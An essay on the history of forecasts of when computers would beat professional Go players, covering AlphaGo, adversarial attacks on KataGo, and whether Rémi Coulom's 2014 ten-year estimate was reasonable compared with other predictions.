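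The Nature paper described AlphaGo's methods in detail in January 2016, and from then on every other team could copy them. Zen had no value network when it lost to Chun-Hsun Chou, a 9p, with two stones that August. Results after January, including the game Zen won against Cho late that year, are therefore partly AlphaGo's results, so we can't use them to estimate when computers would have caught up without DeepMind. They do show that the method worked for other teams, and on much less hardware. Zen played Cho on one computer with 44 processor cores and four GPUs.

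### Beating the programs again

People have since found ways to beat programs much stronger than the AlphaGo that played Fan. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program that top professionals normally cannot beat. The researchers trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs easily beat the attacking program.

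The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then loosely surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to defend it until it is too late to escape. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat KataGo. The same researcher won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

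KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, but this did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo.

Players exploited Go programs in this way before the programs relied on neural networks. In 1995 the program HandTalk beat two trainee professionals who gave it a 13-stone handicap. Three years later, Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games studying its weaknesses, gave it 20 stones and won.

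None of this changes the date on which Coulom's estimate was settled, because he was guessing when a computer would first beat a professional without a handicap. Beating everyone who has had time to search for a program's weaknesses is a different and much harder test.

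## Whether ten years was a reasonable estimate

AlphaGo beat Coulom's estimate by about eight years. The estimate could still have been reasonable, so it helps to know what other people were predicting and what anyone could have known in March 2014.

### Forecasts before 2014

The best-known forecast was much less accurate than Coulom's. In 1997, after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". The journalist who interviewed Hut recalled the remark in a 2016 article that the Deccan Herald also published. People were still repeating the forecast when Coulom made his estimate. Wei quoted it in *Notch one more for computers* in April 2014.

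David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, told the New York Times in 1997 that brute-force searching was worthless for Go and that a program had to "play smart like a person". If that had been true, a very long wait would have been plausible. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search removed much of the reason to believe it.

People who were betting forecast this more accurately. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Computers and games*, Finney (1997) reported that players of an online betting game gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. If the chance was the same every year, those odds imply an even chance by about 2014.

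John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist and strong amateur player, made the forecast with the clearest terms. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. Tromp thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. His thirteen-year forecast was correct. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), he beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010 and lost 1–3 to Zen in January 2012, about a year after the deadline.

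Even for this bet, the players had to settle what hardware was allowed. According to computer-go.info, the original terms allowed any program on any hardware Cook could bring to the site. The players later agreed that about $5,000 of hardware was reasonable, and then that Cook could use a remote computer for five of the seven scheduled games. Zen was probably already strong enough to beat Tromp in 2010, but its author did not let it play. Tromp might have lost the bet if Cook had been able to choose the best program.

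In a 2007 article in IEEE Spectrum, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using Deep Blue's alpha-beta search on much faster hardware. He was right about the date, since AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2017, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force*, a blog post replying to Hsu, had already called Monte Carlo methods the most promising direction. Hsu's article also recalled Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that computers would surpass humans at chess within ten years, which took them forty.

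The closest forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya. In 2011 he extended a trend to project that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Miles Brundage, who researched AI forecasting, pointed this out in a February 2016 blog post, "AlphaGo and AI Progress", but added that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise after progress slowed. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* was similarly optimistic in 2012 because Zen had gained four ranks in three years. A reader later suggested updating it, since progress seemed to have slowed.

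### Forecasts from the same year

Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate to Coulom's in *Superintelligence*, published a few months later. He wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, at this rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Improvement of one dan a year doesn't imply a ten-year wait. The programs were about 3.5 stones behind Yoda, so at that rate they would have caught up in late 2017. Adding another stone or two for the world champion gives 2018 or 2019. Counting every rank from 6-dan amateur to 9-dan professional as a full step gives ten years, but professional ranks are much closer together than that. Bostrom may have reached the number in some other way. Later writers on AI forecasting have cited this passage as evidence that AlphaGo was far ahead of the trend, but extending the trend in the passage gives a date of about 2018.

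In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues believed that programs would "eventually" match the best humans if researchers kept refining Monte Carlo search and adding "a dash of knowledge", but they gave no date. They didn't mention neural networks for Go. They also wrote that machine learning had not yet produced a really successful program for playing games in general from their rules alone. So a few months after the Yoda game, three experienced researchers still expected progress to come from improving the existing method.

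| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | A hundred years, maybe longer | Lee lost after 19 years |
| 1997 | Online bettors | 60% chance before 2020 | It happened |
| 1997 | Tromp | No program beats him in a match before 2011 | Correct, but he lost in 2012 |
| 2007 | Hsu | Within ten years, by brute force | Right date, different method |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Around 2015 | About a year early |
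| 2014 | Coulom | About ten years | About eight years late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About a decade at the current rate | About eight years late |
| 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | Eventually | Too vague to score |

### Did experts expect another decade?

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan in January 2016, Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat an elite professional. He didn't name any of them. He may have been counting ten years from that announcement when he later described AlphaGo's victory over Lee as a decade early.

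Others described similar expectations at the time. Lisy (2016) wrote in *AI technologies hit the Go World*, a European Go Federation article, that most people had expected a computer to beat a professional 5 to 10 years later than it did. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan match, recalled that Go players felt it would take "another 10 years or so". The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go*, that many experts had not expected it within a decade. Francesca Rossi of IBM said only that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon".

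The similar estimate in CNRS News deserves more weight because it came from two specialists, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud. Teytaud had written about Monte Carlo tree search in Go with Couëtoux and Müller.

All these people were describing earlier expectations after learning the result, when memory is unreliable, and journalists collecting reactions are likely to quote people who were surprised. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion before the match, and thought that claims of a long wait came from "cherry-picked and unscientific" polls. Coulom was the only person he named as having made such a forecast.

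Some experts expected a shorter wait. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, when a superhuman Go program would exist. Bowling said it would take five years at most. Brundage also cites Alex Champandard's account of a meeting around that time where game AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage says he and others had called Coulom too pessimistic, on Twitter and elsewhere, well before DeepMind's announcement.

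Bowling's answer is useful evidence against a consensus, but it isn't fair to compare it with Coulom's estimate, because Coulom gave his before the move-predicting networks of December 2014 appeared and Bowling answered afterward.

The evidence suggests that many people close to the subject expected to wait five or ten more years for computers to beat professionals, and that some expected a shorter wait, though nobody had done a proper survey. Some have since claimed that nearly every attentive AI researcher knew it would happen in about 2015, but that is hard to believe when people who wrote Go programs were surprised. Petr Baudis, who wrote Pachi, told Lisy that he was very surprised, like "about everyone in the Computer Go world".

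### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, called the Fan result a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. During the Lee match, he connected AlphaGo's success to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson (Yudkowsky, 2016, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*). Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could leap far ahead of the others, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many organisations, which would trade parts and expertise as AI improved.

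AlphaGo resembled what Yudkowsky described. DeepMind kept Monte Carlo tree search but built most of the rest itself, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, it did not work with any company that sold Go programs. Five months after beating Fan, DeepMind had a program that could beat Lee. If one newcomer can do this, extrapolating from the past progress of existing programs is a poor way to predict when computers will beat professionals.

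The size of the jump is good evidence for this view. AlphaGo on a single machine was about 1,000 Elo points above Crazy Stone, and no other public program was close to it. The claim of a decade is weaker, because at the average pace from 2008 to 2014, programs would have reached an even game with Yoda in early 2018. To get a date a decade or more away, one has to give most of the weight to the plateau after 2012. Yudkowsky's theory could explain the jump afterwards, but he later admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

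Hanson replied that success at one narrow task was weak evidence about AI systems that would need to do many different things. This is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's larger conclusion, but it doesn't support Coulom's estimate, which was only about that narrow task.

Brundage objected to the trend itself because it came from very small teams with modest computers, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and tested AlphaGo on up to 280 GPUs. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of much greater resources. He noted that AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and one GPU was "only slightly higher" than Crazy Stone and Zen.

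That understates the improvement in the method. The one-GPU version was rated about 2,200 and Crazy Stone about 1,900, and a 300-point lead should mean winning about 85% of games. The one-GPU version also had only two seconds a move in that test, while the other programs were rated on games at five seconds a move. Still, Brundage was right that GPUs mattered, since much of the single-machine version's lead over Crazy Stone came from having eight of them instead of one.

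Other programs had started improving again before DeepMind announced its result, which is better evidence for his view. A program by one or two Facebook researchers gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen that used neural networks reached 7 dan there in January 2016, one rank above Zen's level in 2012. So the plateau was ending without AlphaGo. But even at 7 dan, Zen was still two or three stones behind a player like Yoda, and there is no sign that any of these programs would have beaten Lee that spring.

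Brundage never calculated the adjusted trend. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule" based on the reported record, but that it was unclear whether it was still ahead after allowing for the extra people, data and hardware. To make that allowance in 2014, a forecaster would also have had to predict how much DeepMind would spend.

Before the Lee match, he extrapolated from DeepMind's measurements of how AlphaGo's rating rose with more GPUs, and found that extra thinking time and hardware might be enough to reach Lee's level. Because DeepMind was also improving the program, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance. Jonathan Schaeffer told Scientific American that he would bet on Lee, though he thought AlphaGo might catch up within a year or two. Baudis said he would also bet on Lee if Lee had a computer Go expert to advise him. The simple extrapolation was more accurate than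 either specialist's judgement, though one match is a small test.

A much longer record also suggests an earlier date than Coulom's. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2020) found that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than the best humans by 2017. They took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Her starting date is rough, because early programs seldom played in human tournaments and she relied on informed guesses.

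Computers improved from 30 kyu in 1987 to about 5.5 dan in 2014, a gain of 34.5 ranks in 27 years, or 1.3 a year. At that rate, they would have gained the last 3.5 ranks by late 2016. But beginners gain ranks far more easily than strong players do, so this projection is probably too optimistic.

Grace's 30 years is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that AI spends very little time near human level, because it includes the decades programs spent at amateur level. Yudkowsky was talking about the level of the best players, which he joked that programs had roughly matched for "a week in late January". Programs passed through the professional ranks in a year or two, which left very little time to revise a forecast once they were getting close.

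### What Coulom could have known

In March 2014, the most direct evidence was discouraging, because the programs had been stuck at four stones for two years.

There were also reasons to expect faster progress. Neural networks had greatly improved image recognition since 2012, and recognising good shapes on a Go board is a similar problem. In 2013 DeepMind had published a network that learned to play Atari video games, and Google bought the company in January 2014. A forecaster could have seen that a well-funded team might soon try Go, but had much less reason to think the attempt would work. Programmers had used neural networks for Go since at least NeuroGo in 1996, and none of those programs had kept up with the ones that used Monte Carlo search.

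But when Coulom made his estimate, nobody had trained a value network good enough to judge positions on the full board, and nobody could have known how many people and processors DeepMind would give to a Go project it hadn't yet started. Baudis told Lisy that AlphaGo's main advances didn't address what programmers had considered the fundamental problem, which was that tree search could not solve a complicated local fight and remember the answer. He guessed that training the networks on a home gaming computer would take three to five years. A long wait looked realistic to someone working with that kind of equipment.

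Coulom never said how uncertain his estimate was, and that affects how surprising AlphaGo's early success should have been. Suppose he meant an even chance within ten years, with the same chance of a breakthrough each year. Then the chance of a win was about 10% by October 2015 and about 13% by March 2016, which is unlikely but not extremely so. If he instead expected programs to improve slowly, one stone at a time, he would have thought a win within two years almost impossible, and AlphaGo's success would be much stronger evidence against his estimate.

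Ten years was a defensible guess based on the plateau alone, but too long given everything public at the time. The longer record of Go programs pointed to 2018 or earlier, and deep learning was a good reason not to assume the plateau would last. Five or six years would have been a better middle estimate, though still three or four years too long given when AlphaGo arrived.
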